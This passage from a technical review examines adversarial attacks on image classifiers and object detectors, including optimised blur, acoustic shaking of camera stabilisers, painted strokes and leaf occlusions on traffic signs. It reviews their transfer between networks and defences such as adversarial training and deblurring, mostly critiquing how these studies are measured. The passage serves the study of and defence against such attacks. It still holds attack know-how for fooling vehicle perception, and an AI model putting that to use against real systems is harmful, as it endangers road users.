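|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Create a chosen object | 16.6–46.2 | 17.1 | 75.7 | 43.9 | 37.9 |
| Alter to a chosen label | 16.6–34.1 | 81.4 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 21.7 |

These figures don't suggest that the attacks are much less effective with a real camera than in simulation. The comparison is rough, though, because the simulated averages cover many combinations of objects, while each video had one goal, such as getting a car classified as a boat.

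Optimisation may contribute little to the high success rates for hiding objects. In an early example from Ji and colleagues, an ordinary Photoshop motion blur of medium strength made a car undetectable. A recording in which the sound caused an equally strong but arbitrary blur would show how much optimisation adds. Arbitrary blur seems less likely to make the detector find a nonexistent bus in 75.7% of the frames.

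The 1,800 frames also come from only 12 videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it is safer to count four hiding trials than 600. An attack that works in half of all scenes would still succeed in all four about one time in 16. The videos establish that sound can cause these errors in a moving car, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so with other phones, detectors or roads. Ji and colleagues didn't attack a camera built into an autonomous vehicle, and they write that "it's not clear what products today are at risk".

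### How far a stabiliser can move the picture

Hardware limits the blur that sound can produce. According to *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, stabilisers that move the lens can typically displace the image by at most 1% to 3% of its width. That is three to nine pixels in Inception-v3's 299-pixel input images. ABBA's main experiments allowed shifts of up to 40%, or about 120 pixels. The vibration also produces two distinct edges rather than the smear of ordinary motion blur. ABBA's digital success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a sound attack would work through such a stabiliser.

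*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* includes vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur because of the Poltergeist attack, but creates the blur and sets its strength in software, without the attack hardware.

A more recent physical test produced a much smaller effect. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) fixed an unstabilised webcam to a speaker and pointed it at a monitor showing 100 photographs. They played tones of up to 200 hertz for three seconds per photograph and ran the detector YOLO11 on the recordings. At the worst frequencies, 20 to 30 and 155 to 180 hertz, the detection rate fell by nearly 10%. The likely cause is resonance in the camera's housing or its lightweight autofocus lens.

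The attackers in this test looked for frequencies that visibly distorted the video, and didn't fit the blur to the detector or the photograph, so the result is closer to a fixed blur than to ABBA. The detection rate may also understate the damage, because it is the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, which leaves out objects the detector misses completely.

Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that low tones would work from further away than ultrasound, and they call the attack "hardware-agnostic". Their experiment doesn't test either claim, because the speaker shook the camera through direct contact and they used only one camera model.

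### Photographing strokes

Gupta and colleagues ran a small physical test of STROKE. They photographed finished adversarial pictures with a Pixel 7 phone from 20 centimetres away, without tilting it, and classified the photographs with ResNet-50. The success rate was 99% for the digital pictures and 46% for the photographs. Under a similar procedure, the success rate of IMPACT, which uses irregular patches, fell less, from 85% to 52%.

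A difference in shape could explain this. Suppose a white stroke one pixel wide, with a value of 1.0, crosses a dark area with a value of 0.1. If the camera's pixel grid is shifted half a pixel to one side, the stroke covers half of each of two pixels, and both record 0.55. In a wide patch, this mixing happens only along the edges. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe the same mixing when the distance between camera and patch changes. They group a patch's pixels into larger clusters to make it less sensitive to scale. The merging step in Yang and colleagues' IMPACT may have a similar benefit.

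But the six-point gap between the two attacks may be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues call the trials preliminary and don't say how many pictures they used. With 100 pictures for each attack, random variation could easily produce a gap of this size.

A more basic problem is the lack of an error rate for photographs of the unaltered pictures. If ResNet-50 mislabels some of those too, part of the 46% comes from rephotographing and not from the strokes. The camera also photographed a finished picture, with the strokes and object on the same flat surface. Real tape or paint on a curved, unevenly lit object would be a harder test, especially from more than one angle.

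Some printed patterns remain much more effective when photographed. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of detectors for aerial pictures, a printed patch worked nearly as well as its digital version and continued to work under real motion blur, produced with three palm-sized toy cars. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) reports lower success rates for printed textures against a video model, 32.1% when the model had to anticipate an action and 28.2% when it had to recognise one. Stronger blur during capture made these textures less effective. Blur can therefore cause errors itself but also weaken a masking attack, particularly one that relies on fine detail.

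### Leaves that exist only in software

Everyday objects can cover a sign more naturally, but studies often add them only to digital images. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American traffic signs. The search varied the leaf's position, used eight angles, and tried sizes from a tenth to half of the sign's area. For ten of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf, at least one placement caused a wrong label. The stop sign was misclassified only with the maple leaf, and the yield sign was classified correctly with all three leaves.

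The argument for using leaves is that nobody would suspect an attack, since a leaf can stick to a sign by itself. But a real leaf curls, casts a shadow and may not stay where the attacker puts it, and pasting in pictures of leaves tests none of this. A leaf at the top of the size range might also hide the sign from a driver. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also uses digital obstructions and shadows, designed to be physically plausible. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* imitates damage to signs and reports that it misleads networks in physical tests as well as digital ones.

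Physical tests can use more than a few photographs. Bagley and colleagues use screens and cardboard cut-outs to vary real-world conditions systematically, so they can compare patches under the same conditions. The same approach would suit strokes and leaves, with photographs of the uncovered object as a baseline. Testing each photograph on several networks would add little work, but ABBA's simulator experiment is the only one of these physical tests of blur and strokes reported to do this.

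## Whether an image that fools one model fools another

An attacker who has made an adversarial image against one network can try it on others with almost no extra effort. Guo and colleagues tested ABBA this way on the four convolutional networks from their main experiment, using each in turn as the source and the other three as targets. The four networks have closely related designs. Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are later versions of Inception-v3, and Xception reworks the same design. The attack would therefore probably work less well on an unrelated model.

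### ABBA on three related targets

The table below gives success rates (%) for images made against Inception-v3. For the learned blur mask, Guo and colleagues adapted Fong and Vedaldi's method, which searches for a small region that changes the label when blurred. DIM is a version of MI-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation, so that the noise depends less on the exact position of each pixel. Retention (%) is based on the target mean, the average over the three targets.

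| | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception | Target mean | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 65 |
| Defocus blur | 30.0 | 16.8 | 11.1 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 52 |
| Learned blur mask | 34.7 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 7 |
| ABBA | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 48 |
| Free kernel for each pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 76 |
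| MI-FGSM (noise) | 97.8 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 47.1 | 48 |
| DIM (noise) | 98.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 72 |

Retention ranges from 7% to 76% within this one experiment, so it makes little sense to say that blur in general transfers well or badly. ABBA and MI-FGSM both retain 48%, but MI-FGSM starts from a higher success rate and fools the target models about one and a half times as often. Gaussian blur retains more than ABBA but fools every target model on fewer images.

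The results are similar for the other three sources. Across all four, ABBA retains 47% to 56% and the free kernels retain 76% to 87%. On the three sources for which Guo and colleagues had noise results, MI-FGSM retains 48% to 67% and DIM retains 72% to 84%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that their method transfers better than the leading noise attacks. For these undefended networks, the figures support this only for the free kernels, and only against some of the noise attacks. Even single-step FGSM fools the three targets more often than ABBA does, at 36.2% on average. The claim rests mainly on their results for defended networks. Part of the free kernels' success may also come from changes larger than the usual limit on noise.

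The comparison with MI-FGSM is a little unfair to ABBA. ABBA stops as soon as the source model mislabels the image, so some of its images are altered only just enough to fool that model. MI-FGSM normally completes all its steps, even if the label has already changed.

### The blur that hardly transfers at all

For all four source models, the learned mask's success rate on the source matches Gaussian blur's to the last decimal, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely, the search for the mask started from the images on which Gaussian blur had succeeded, then removed as much of the blur as it could while keeping the label wrong.

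If so, the two rows are close to a controlled experiment, because the same images fool the source model in both and only the amount of blur left differs. Trimming the blur to what is needed to fool Inception-v3 cuts the average success rate on the target models from 22.4% to 2.5%.

Even the 2.5% may be mostly mistakes that the target models make on sharp pictures. In the study's gentlest tests, Inception-v4 mislabelled 2.3% of the pictures, Inception-ResNet-v2 0.4% and Xception 2.7%, an average of 1.8%. These rates are rough upper limits on each network's errors before any attack. Errors this small make little difference to the results for the other blur attacks.

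### Comparing transferred blur with ordinary blur

ABBA leads Gaussian blur by 31 percentage points on Inception-v3 itself and by nine on the three targets. Inception-v3, the source in the main paper, is the least favourable of the four sources for ABBA. With the other three, ABBA's lead is 41 to 52 points on the source and 20 to 28 on the targets.

None of these leads is very reliable, because nobody matched the strengths of the two blurs, and the Gaussian blur's strength probably varied with the source.

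An attacker without access to Inception-v4 can transfer an ABBA image to it or simply blur the picture, so it is more useful to ask how often ordinary blur fools the target itself. The first four rows of this table show the percentage of ABBA's images that fool each network. The last two show the success rate of ordinary blur when the blurring software works directly on that network.

| | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
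|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, made on Inception-v3 | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| ABBA, made on Inception-v4 | 39.5 | 74.9 | 37.3 | 43.2 |
| ABBA, made on Inception-ResNet-v2 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 71.6 | 44.2 |
| ABBA, made on Xception | 32.3 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 73.1 |
| Gaussian blur on the network itself | 34.7 | 26.7 | 20.1 | 32.5 |
| Defocus blur on the network itself | 30.0 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 36.8 |

ABBA images made on one network fool a different network 36.6% of the time, averaged over the 12 pairs, compared with 28.5% for Gaussian blur and 31.6% for defocus blur. ABBA's optimisation therefore seems to add about five to eight percentage points to the success rate on another network, compared with about 40 on the network it was optimised against.

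This estimate is rough, mainly because the strengths were not matched, which could make it too high or too low. A smaller problem is that the software could probably check the target model's output while adjusting the ordinary blur, which an attacker without access can't do. But a picture the model misclassifies at one strength will usually be misclassified at a greater one too, so blurring every picture as much as the limit allows should work almost as well.

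The version of ABBA with equal weights is a better-matched comparison, although Guo and colleagues made it to test deblurring software. Optimising the weights adds 29 percentage points to the success rate on Inception-v3, the source model. On the target models it adds about 11 points, raising the rate from 20.8% to 31.1% on Inception-v4 and from 18.5% to 30.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2. A little over a third of the gain therefore carries over to these two related networks.

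Images with stronger blur also transfer better. At the widest settings tested, ABBA fooled Inception-v3 on 94.8% of the pictures, and the highest rates for the other three networks were 68.5%, 68.4% and 72.1%. Those three rates must be for images made against Inception-v3 and tried on the others, because ABBA fooled Inception-v4 directly on 74.9% at narrower settings. The average rate on the other three networks rises from 48% to 73% of the rate on Inception-v3 as the blur gets stronger. Without a preset blur of the same strength for comparison, we can't say how much of that rise, if any, comes from the attack.

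All of these figures are for blur computed in software. When a simulated camera captured the blur, retention was at most 17%.

### Filters and a single step of blur

Warnecke and Rieck tested their learned filters on networks the filters had not been optimised for. A filter made for Inception succeeded almost three times as often on ResNet as on Inception. The filter made for VGG did slightly better on ResNet than the filter made for ResNet.

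Retention above 100% means that the target is easier to fool than the source. Warnecke and Rieck explain the VGG result partly by image quality. The VGG filter had a PSNR of 19.9 decibels and the ResNet filter 20.3, so the VGG filter's mean squared error was about 10% larger. Even this small difference may be enough to reverse the order of two similar attacks.

The paper concludes that filters transfer across all three networks. This is probably partly because each filter has to work on a collection of pictures, so it can't depend on the details of any one. But these filters can sharpen as well as smooth, so we can't infer much about blur alone from this result.

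*Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* (2021) also uses the name *adversarial blurring*, for a method of training detectors of fake faces. A side experiment tests the method as an attack on ImageNet classifiers, using all 50,000 validation images, a kernel five pixels wide and a single gradient step. It compares the attack with FGSM at 16/255, with Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as sources and targets. The paper concludes that the blurred images "transfer reasonably well".

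The experiment is far larger than Guo and colleagues' test, but it measures the target's accuracy on the altered pictures rather than the attack's success rate. The three networks label between 77.2% and 80.3% of the sharp pictures correctly, so if Inception-v4 labeled 70% of the blurred pictures correctly, the blur would have lowered its accuracy by about ten points. Reading that result as a 30% success rate would overstate the blur's effect about threefold.

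### Strokes on other networks

For masks, the most direct evidence comes from the supplement to STROKE. Gupta and colleagues tested finished images from the nominal 2% setting on other networks in three groups: commonly used convolutional networks and transformers together, convolutional networks only, and transformers only. Transfer was moderate at best between related convolutional networks, and lower between convolutional networks and transformers. This result is more relevant to an attacker with only one try than the "shared vulnerability", which comes from running a new search against each model.

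How far the strokes transfer also depends on when the search stops. An average run took 176 rounds on VGG-16 and 180 on DenseNet-121, or about seven strokes at 25 trials per stroke. On DeiT-B it took 592 rounds, or about two dozen strokes, so the images made against DeiT-B hide and recolour much more of the picture. If they transferred better, the extra strokes might be the only reason. Comparing source models fairly would require the same number of strokes in every image, for instance by letting the search continue after the first error.

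The counting rule is also a problem, because Gupta and colleagues count any change in the target's label, including a change from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one. Such changes are possible because they chose pictures that the source labels correctly, and the target may label some of them wrongly. They also don't report how often the same amount of randomly placed strokes changes a target's label. Small scattered coverings cause classifiers to make mistakes even when placed at random, so the rate may not be negligible.

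### Different training data, architecture and balance

Every network in the experiments so far was trained on ImageNet, but a real attacker may not know what pictures the target was trained on. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) separately varies the three factors in its acronym: the source of the training data, the architecture of the model and the balance between the categories. Each can match or differ between attacker and target, which gives eight cases.

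Alecci and colleagues trained models to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google. They trained AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11 on each set at four levels of balance, ranging from equal numbers in both categories to one picture in the first category for every four in the second. This made 24 models per task and 72 in all.

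They then compared seven computed noise attacks with six simple alterations, including a box blur and a black square placed at random near the centre. Neither the blur nor the square is computed from a model's gradients, so their effect doesn't depend on how closely the attacker's model resembles the target.

Noise attacks worked much better when the source and target models had the same architecture, even if their data came from different search engines, and almost always failed when the architectures differed. TI-FGSM, a variant of FGSM designed for transfer, beat the other noise attacks in most cases but depended on the architecture in the same way. On the hardest task, telling men from women, TI-FGSM succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight cases.

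The simple alterations were generally weak, but they beat a computed noise attack in about a quarter of comparisons. Alecci and colleagues compared each of the six alterations with each of the seven noise attacks in all eight cases, which made 336 comparisons per task. The simple alteration won 79 times for bikes, 81 times for cats and dogs, and 101 times for men and women. These wins were concentrated in the four cases where the architectures differed.

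Alecci and colleagues conclude from this that simple alterations are "solid offensive black-box techniques". That seems generous, since they also write that the alterations are not effective on these models in general. The alterations improved relative to the noise mostly because the noise lost its effect. Still, an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture might do as well with a black square as with a gradient-based attack, which makes the black square a useful baseline for claims that a computed mask transfers.

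The study is also one of the few to set a common limit for blur, masks and noise. For each attack, Alecci and colleagues chose the strength that caused the most errors while keeping the average structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals at 0.4 or above. But this limit restricts some attacks much more than others. A black square leaves the rest of the picture intact, so in principle it could cover about 60% of the area before the average SSIM fell to 0.4. The square was the most effective of the six attacks and altered the pictures most.

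A network with only two categories still has to choose one of them when a picture is completely illegible, and on a balanced test it will be wrong half the time. We would therefore expect a 50% success rate from destroying the picture. On ImageNet, the same destruction would give a success rate of nearly 100%, so results from the two kinds of test aren't comparable.

The balance of the training data also mattered. When a target model was trained on four times as many images of women as of men, TI-FGSM could nearly always make it mislabel a man, whichever source model it used, but making it mislabel a woman was extremely difficult. An average over both categories would hide this difference. The effect of the data's origin was less clear and varied with the task.

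*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeats the design with nine kinds of hardened training added to the ordinary kind, for 240 target configurations per task. It includes 120,960 evaluations of computed noise and 8,640 of simple alterations, again with box blur and a random black square. The noise always comes from a model with ordinary training, so the attacker never has a source hardened in the same way as the target. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies a reduced version of the design to detectors of fake faces. It keeps the categories balanced, which leaves four cases, where the source and target differ in data, architecture, both or neither.

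### What noise attacks achieve now

MI-FGSM is an outdated baseline for judging blur attacks. Wang and colleagues benchmarked more than a hundred transfer attacks. They generated noise against ResNet-50 for 1,000 images, kept it within the usual limit of 16/255, and tested it on three other convolutional networks and four transformers. The table shows average success rates (%) for five attacks. I-FGSM applies FGSM in ten small steps. MEF searches for noise that still works when the image changes slightly, and OPS adds random transformations and random perturbations to the gradient calculation.

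| | ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.8 |

All five attacks succeed almost every time on the source model, but their success rates on transformers range from 12% to 95%, so success on the source does not predict transfer. For the three older attacks, success also falls by roughly 40% to 60% between convolutional targets and transformers. This suggests that ABBA, which was tested on related convolutional networks, could do much worse on a transformer. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Warnecke and Rieck included a transformer among their targets, which is the largest gap in the evidence on blur attacks.

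The gap between 37% for transferred ABBA and 95% or more for OPS may reflect the years of work spent on making noise transfer as much as any limit of blur. Much of that work consists of general techniques, such as averaging gradients over several altered copies of the picture, that an attacker could in principle also use to choose ABBA's weights.

Even researchers who study noise attacks often compare new methods with weak ones. Wang and colleagues found that several methods fail to beat an older one, VMI-FGSM. It averages 52.7% over all the models they tested, while AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, both published later, average 36.3% and 39.9%. Some attacks that transform the input had looked strong only because their developers compared them with attacks from a different and generally weaker category.

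The choice of source model makes a large difference too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks on 181 models, with smaller noise limits of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10. Against ordinary ImageNet models, noise made with ordinary source models lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points more than noise made with the best defended source. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 49 points. Defended sources worked better against defended targets.

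This matters for reading the blur and mask results, since nearly all of them come from ordinary source models. It also shows that a transfer test has to cover a wide range of models, because one source and three targets, as in the main table for ABBA, can easily make transfer look stronger or weaker than it is.

### High transfer from ruined pictures

*Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) gives an extreme example of what happens when a test ignores strength. It used Inception-v3, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and counted only pictures that the source network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest noise that changes the label. Images made with the basic form of this attack fooled the other two networks only 6% to 17% of the time.

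A mistake of scale made PGD against Inception-v3 seem far better, with a transfer rate of 100% on both targets. Inception-v3 takes pixel values from −1 to 1, but the noise limit of 8 was meant for values from 0 to 255. The attack had changed some pixels by nearly the whole range and left nothing but noise. With the limit corrected to 8/127.5, the transfer rates fell to 19% and 14%. Another version of Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred at 97% to 100% because most of its images were blank.

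Lindqvist concludes that a high transfer rate can be a sign of a broken image. This warning applies even more to blur and masks, because they lack the customary limit that a reader can check for noise. An image may still look like an ordinary bad photograph after the blur kernel is made two or three times as wide, but it will then fool almost any network.

In her tests, continuing an attack past the source model's first error also improved transfer, but only modestly. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting that makes it continue until the source is confident in the wrong label. The highest setting made the noise against Inception-v3 more than ten times larger, but raised transfer rates only from 17% to 22% on VGG19 and from 12% to 17% on ResNet-50. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for ABBA or STROKE.

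### Errors that were there before the attack

A target's mistakes on unaltered pictures can inflate its apparent vulnerability. Wang and colleagues count every mislabelled image as a successful attack. One defended network in their benchmark mislabels 39.7% of the images from I-FGSM and 40.6% of those from the stronger MI-FGSM. Most of these errors must occur even without an attack. The problem is slight for Guo and colleagues' networks, as we have seen. A simple remedy is to test only with pictures that all the models label correctly when unaltered.

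It is harder to decide whether a transfer rate should include images that failed to fool the source model. The decision hardly matters for a strong attack. MI-FGSM fools the source, Inception-v3, on 97.8% of the images and the target, Inception-v4, on 47.1%, so between 46% and 48% of the images that fooled the source must also have fooled the target. ABBA's rates are 65.6% and 31.2%, which add up to less than 100%, so that share could in theory be anything from 0% to 48%.

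ABBA stops as soon as it fools the source model, so an image that succeeds quickly is only lightly blurred. Images on which it fails go through all ten rounds and tend to end up with the most blur. Some of these may well fool the target simply because they are so blurred, and they would then count towards ABBA's transfer rate even though they never fooled the source. The same can happen with STROKE, since the images that take longest to fool the source collect the most strokes. Reporting the transfer rate both over all images and over only those that fooled the source would show how much this matters, without extra experiments.

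### A fairer test

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks on models that the attacker can't inspect. They found that some new methods outperform older ones only because the older ones were given less information than they could have used. They also object to comparing transfer attacks after an equal number of steps, because attackers care about time and some faster attacks succeed more often when they run for as long as slower ones. By this reasoning, comparing ten rounds of ABBA with ten steps of MI-FGSM may not be fair.

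The most important thing missing from tests of blur and masks is a control of equal strength. Matching a Gaussian kernel to a motion kernel is awkward because there is no agreed measure of how much each one removes. It would be easier to swap the alterations among the pictures. The attacker would compute a blur for each of 1,000 pictures and test the blurred pictures on the target model, then apply each blur to a different picture, chosen at random, and test those. Both sets use the same kernels, so they differ only in whether each blur was made for the picture it is on.

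Suppose that the matched blurs fool the target on 31% of the pictures and the swapped ones on 24%. Fitting each blur to its picture would then account for seven percentage points, and ordinary damage for the other 24. The same procedure works for strokes, and it preserves their number, colours and sizes. It would not distinguish ordinary damage from a blur that is harmful on every picture, such as one of Warnecke and Rieck's filters. The natural control for such a blur is a preset filter of the same size and image quality.

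The test should also use both convolutional networks and transformers as sources and as targets, and report the result for every source-target pair rather than an average. The standard error of a success rate near 30% is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 pictures, and about two with the 500 that Gupta and colleagues used, so an advantage of five to eight points, like the one estimated for ABBA above, would be large enough to detect.

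## What defended models withstand, and what can be proved

Most of the transfer tests so far used ordinary models. Defended models have usually learned to resist additive noise through adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures that an attack has just altered. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average error L small over pictures x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises

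the average over (x, y) of max L(θ; x′, y), with x′ in T(x),

where T(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. Developers usually approximate the maximum with a few steps of PGD, and T(x) is nearly always the set of pictures within a small norm of x.

Blurred and masked pictures mostly lie outside that set. In the example row, Gaussian blur made a change of 0.2, more than twelve times a common training limit of 4/255. Noise training therefore doesn't include such pictures. It may still help if the model learns to rely on features that survive blur, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

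Adversarial training works well against the kind of noise used in training. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that LGV, a strong transfer attack, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model but 2.17% of the time against one with a defence from 2020.

### ABBA on the defences of 2017 and 2018

Guo and colleagues tested their blurred pictures on four defences that were prominent at the time. Three are Inception networks trained on noise computed against other networks as well as against themselves. The fourth, HGD, removes noise from a picture before classifying it. The table gives success rates (%) for pictures made against an ordinary Inception-v3. TIDIM is a version of DIM that also averages the gradient over shifted copies of the picture.

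| | Inception-v3, trained with 3 networks | Inception-v3, trained with 4 networks | Inception-ResNet-v2, noise-trained | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 23.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| ABBA | 46.6 | 48.7 | 41.2 | 31.0 |
| Free kernel for each pixel | 69.8 | 72.5 | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| MI-FGSM (noise) | 20.5 | 17.4 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TIDIM (noise) | 46.9 | 47.1 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

ABBA fools these models two to five times as often as MI-FGSM does. Inception-ResNet-v2 allows the most direct comparison, because it was tested both with and without noise training. The training cut MI-FGSM's success rate from 46.4% to 9.5%, but ABBA's rose from 29.7% to 41.2%. Guo and colleagues don't explain the rise, but it doesn't simply reflect a general weakness to blur, because Gaussian blur's success rate hardly changed, from 18.4% to 19.3%.

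The claim that ABBA transfers better than noise depends on which noise attack it is compared with. Averaged over the four defences, ABBA reaches 41.9% and the noise attack TIDIM reaches 42.4%. Noise attacks have improved greatly since then, so these results are mainly of historical interest. They still show that a defence can stop most of one attack's images but few of another's.

The supplement adds three networks that use feature denoising, a method that won a defence competition in 2018. ABBA fooled them on 64% to 66% of the pictures, about as often as it fooled its own source model. The noise attacks seem to do much worse, but the blur and noise figures for these networks probably follow different counting rules, so we shouldn't compare them. On one network, six noise attacks of very different strength all score between 39.0% and 40.0%, which suggests that most of these errors occur without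 any attack. Yet defocus blur applied only to the object scores 10.8%, which would be nearly impossible if that figure included the same errors.

### Strokes and stickers on noise-trained models

Gupta and colleagues ran STROKE on three defended models at the nominal 2% setting, with up to 10,000 rounds. Two are ResNet-50s trained to resist noise. The third, BagNet17 with PatchGuard, is designed to resist patches. Each of BagNet17's internal features depends on only a small window of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only some of them, and PatchGuard masks features that look suspicious.

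| | Success rate (%) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 98.4 | 796 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 noise up to 3.0 | 100.0 | 381 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ noise up to 4/255 | 100.0 | 243 |
| BagNet17 with PatchGuard | 55.2 | 4,817 |

STROKE fooled the noise-trained models on every picture, in fewer than half as many rounds as it needed for the ordinary model. Strokes fall far outside the range of changes these models trained on. A stroke of 24 by 2 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 has an L2 norm of 6, twice the limit used in training, and an attack usually uses several strokes. We can't compare STROKE's 100% directly with LGV's 2.17%, because STROKE runs a new search on each model, while LGV relies on examples transferring from other models.

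PatchGuard stops 44.8% of STROKE's attacks. Gupta and colleagues add that it makes the attack need many more queries, but the increase comes almost entirely from counting each failure as 10,000 rounds. Failures contribute about 4,480 rounds to the average of 4,817, so the successful attacks averaged only about 610 rounds, slightly fewer than the roughly 650 on the ordinary ResNet-50. STROKE's 55.2% success rate doesn't contradict PatchGuard's guarantee, which concerns a single patch, because strokes can lie anywhere in the picture.

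Wu and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2019 with coloured patterns inside a fixed outline. In their face test, the network has to tell ten people apart after the attacker paints eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the picture. The best noise-trained network labelled fewer than 40% of the faces correctly under strong attacks. Without an attack, it labelled fewer than 70% correctly, about 20 points below the original network.

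Wu and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and outputs the most frequent label. Its accuracy on the faces was below 20% and often close to zero. It did better on 40 stop signs with painted stickers, at slightly over 60%, while the best noise-trained network stayed below 50%. Both defences held up much better against the kind of noise they were designed for, so Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the mismatch between that noise and the attacks tested, rather than to a failure of the training.

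### Training on masks and blur

The obvious remedy is to include masks or blur in T(x). Wu and colleagues trained networks on their rectangular occlusion attack and report high accuracy against the eyeglasses, the stickers and a printed patch. Glasses aren't rectangles, so the networks had learned something more general than one shape. Training has to run the attack on every picture repeatedly, so the attack needs its shortcut for choosing where to place the rectangle.

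For blur, Guo and colleagues trained Inception-ResNet-v2 on 1.1 million ImageNet pictures plus 200,000 ABBA pictures. Its error rate on the ordinary motion blur in ImageNet-C fell from 73.0% to 53.2%. They don't report how the network does against ABBA itself, or compare it with one trained on 200,000 extra pictures with ordinary motion blur, which might have helped as much. The original 73.0% error rate also looks high, since an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of those pictures.

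Training a network on attacked pictures, known as adversarial training, can make it more vulnerable to the attack when training pictures are scarce. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. The attacker could black out one 2-by-2-pixel square, or 0.4% of the picture. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training on these masks lowered the error under attack when the subset was large but raised it when the subset was small. The researchers found the same pattern with attacks that alter only the object, such as motion blur on the bird in a photograph.

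They prove that this happens in a simple model. Each input is a list of d numbers. The first is r/2 for one label and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are random, with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move the first number by up to ε_test, which is less than r/2. A classifier that used only the first number would never fail. But when there are fewer training examples than numbers, the random ones also happen to separate the examples, and the classifier learns to use them.

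Adversarial training with attacks of size ε_train has the same effect as moving the examples closer to the boundary between the labels, from r/2 to r/2 − ε_train. The first number then separates them less clearly, so the classifier gives it less weight and depends more on chance patterns. The error under attack is

Φ(−(r/2 − ε_test)(r/2 − ε_train) / γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ measures how well the random numbers separate the n training examples. It is roughly √(d/n). One of the simulations by Clarysse and colleagues has r = 12, d = 1,000 and n = 50, which makes γ about 4.5. If the attack size is also 4.5, ordinary training gives an error of Φ(−2), or about 2%, and adversarial training gives Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. As ε_train approaches 6, the classifier ignores the first number almost completely. An attack on that number can then hardly change its answers, but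 they are no better than guesses.

Masks and object blur fit this model better than faint noise does because they remove the evidence that determines the label, whereas noise can exploit details that matter little to the label. The theorem holds only for linear classifiers, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that something similar happens in networks. Wu and colleagues did not seem to run into this problem, even with only 300 to 500 pictures of each of ten people. This may be because they started from a network already trained to recognise faces.

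### Removing the blur first

Another defence is to sharpen each picture before classifying it. Guo and colleagues tried this with DeblurGANv2, a network that removes motion blur, and then retrained it on ABBA pictures. The table compares the success rates (%) of ABBA and its equal-weight version, both using pictures made against Inception-v3.

| | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
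|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 65.3 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| ABBA, after deblurring | 31.4 | 24.2 | 18.4 |
| ABBA, after retrained deblurring | 22.9 | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| Equal weights | 36.4 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Equal weights, after deblurring | 15.2 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Equal weights, after retrained deblurring | 26.4 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

Deblurring cuts ABBA's success on Inception-v3 by about half, and the success of the equal-weight version by slightly more. On the other two networks, ABBA loses 22% and 39% of its success, while equal-weight blur loses 52% and 75%. ABBA's uneven weights therefore make the blur harder to remove. This is not very surprising, because DeblurGANv2 was trained on blur with nearly equal weights. In further tests with kernels of 15 to 35 pixels, deblurring reduced ABBA's success by a smaller share as the kernel grew.

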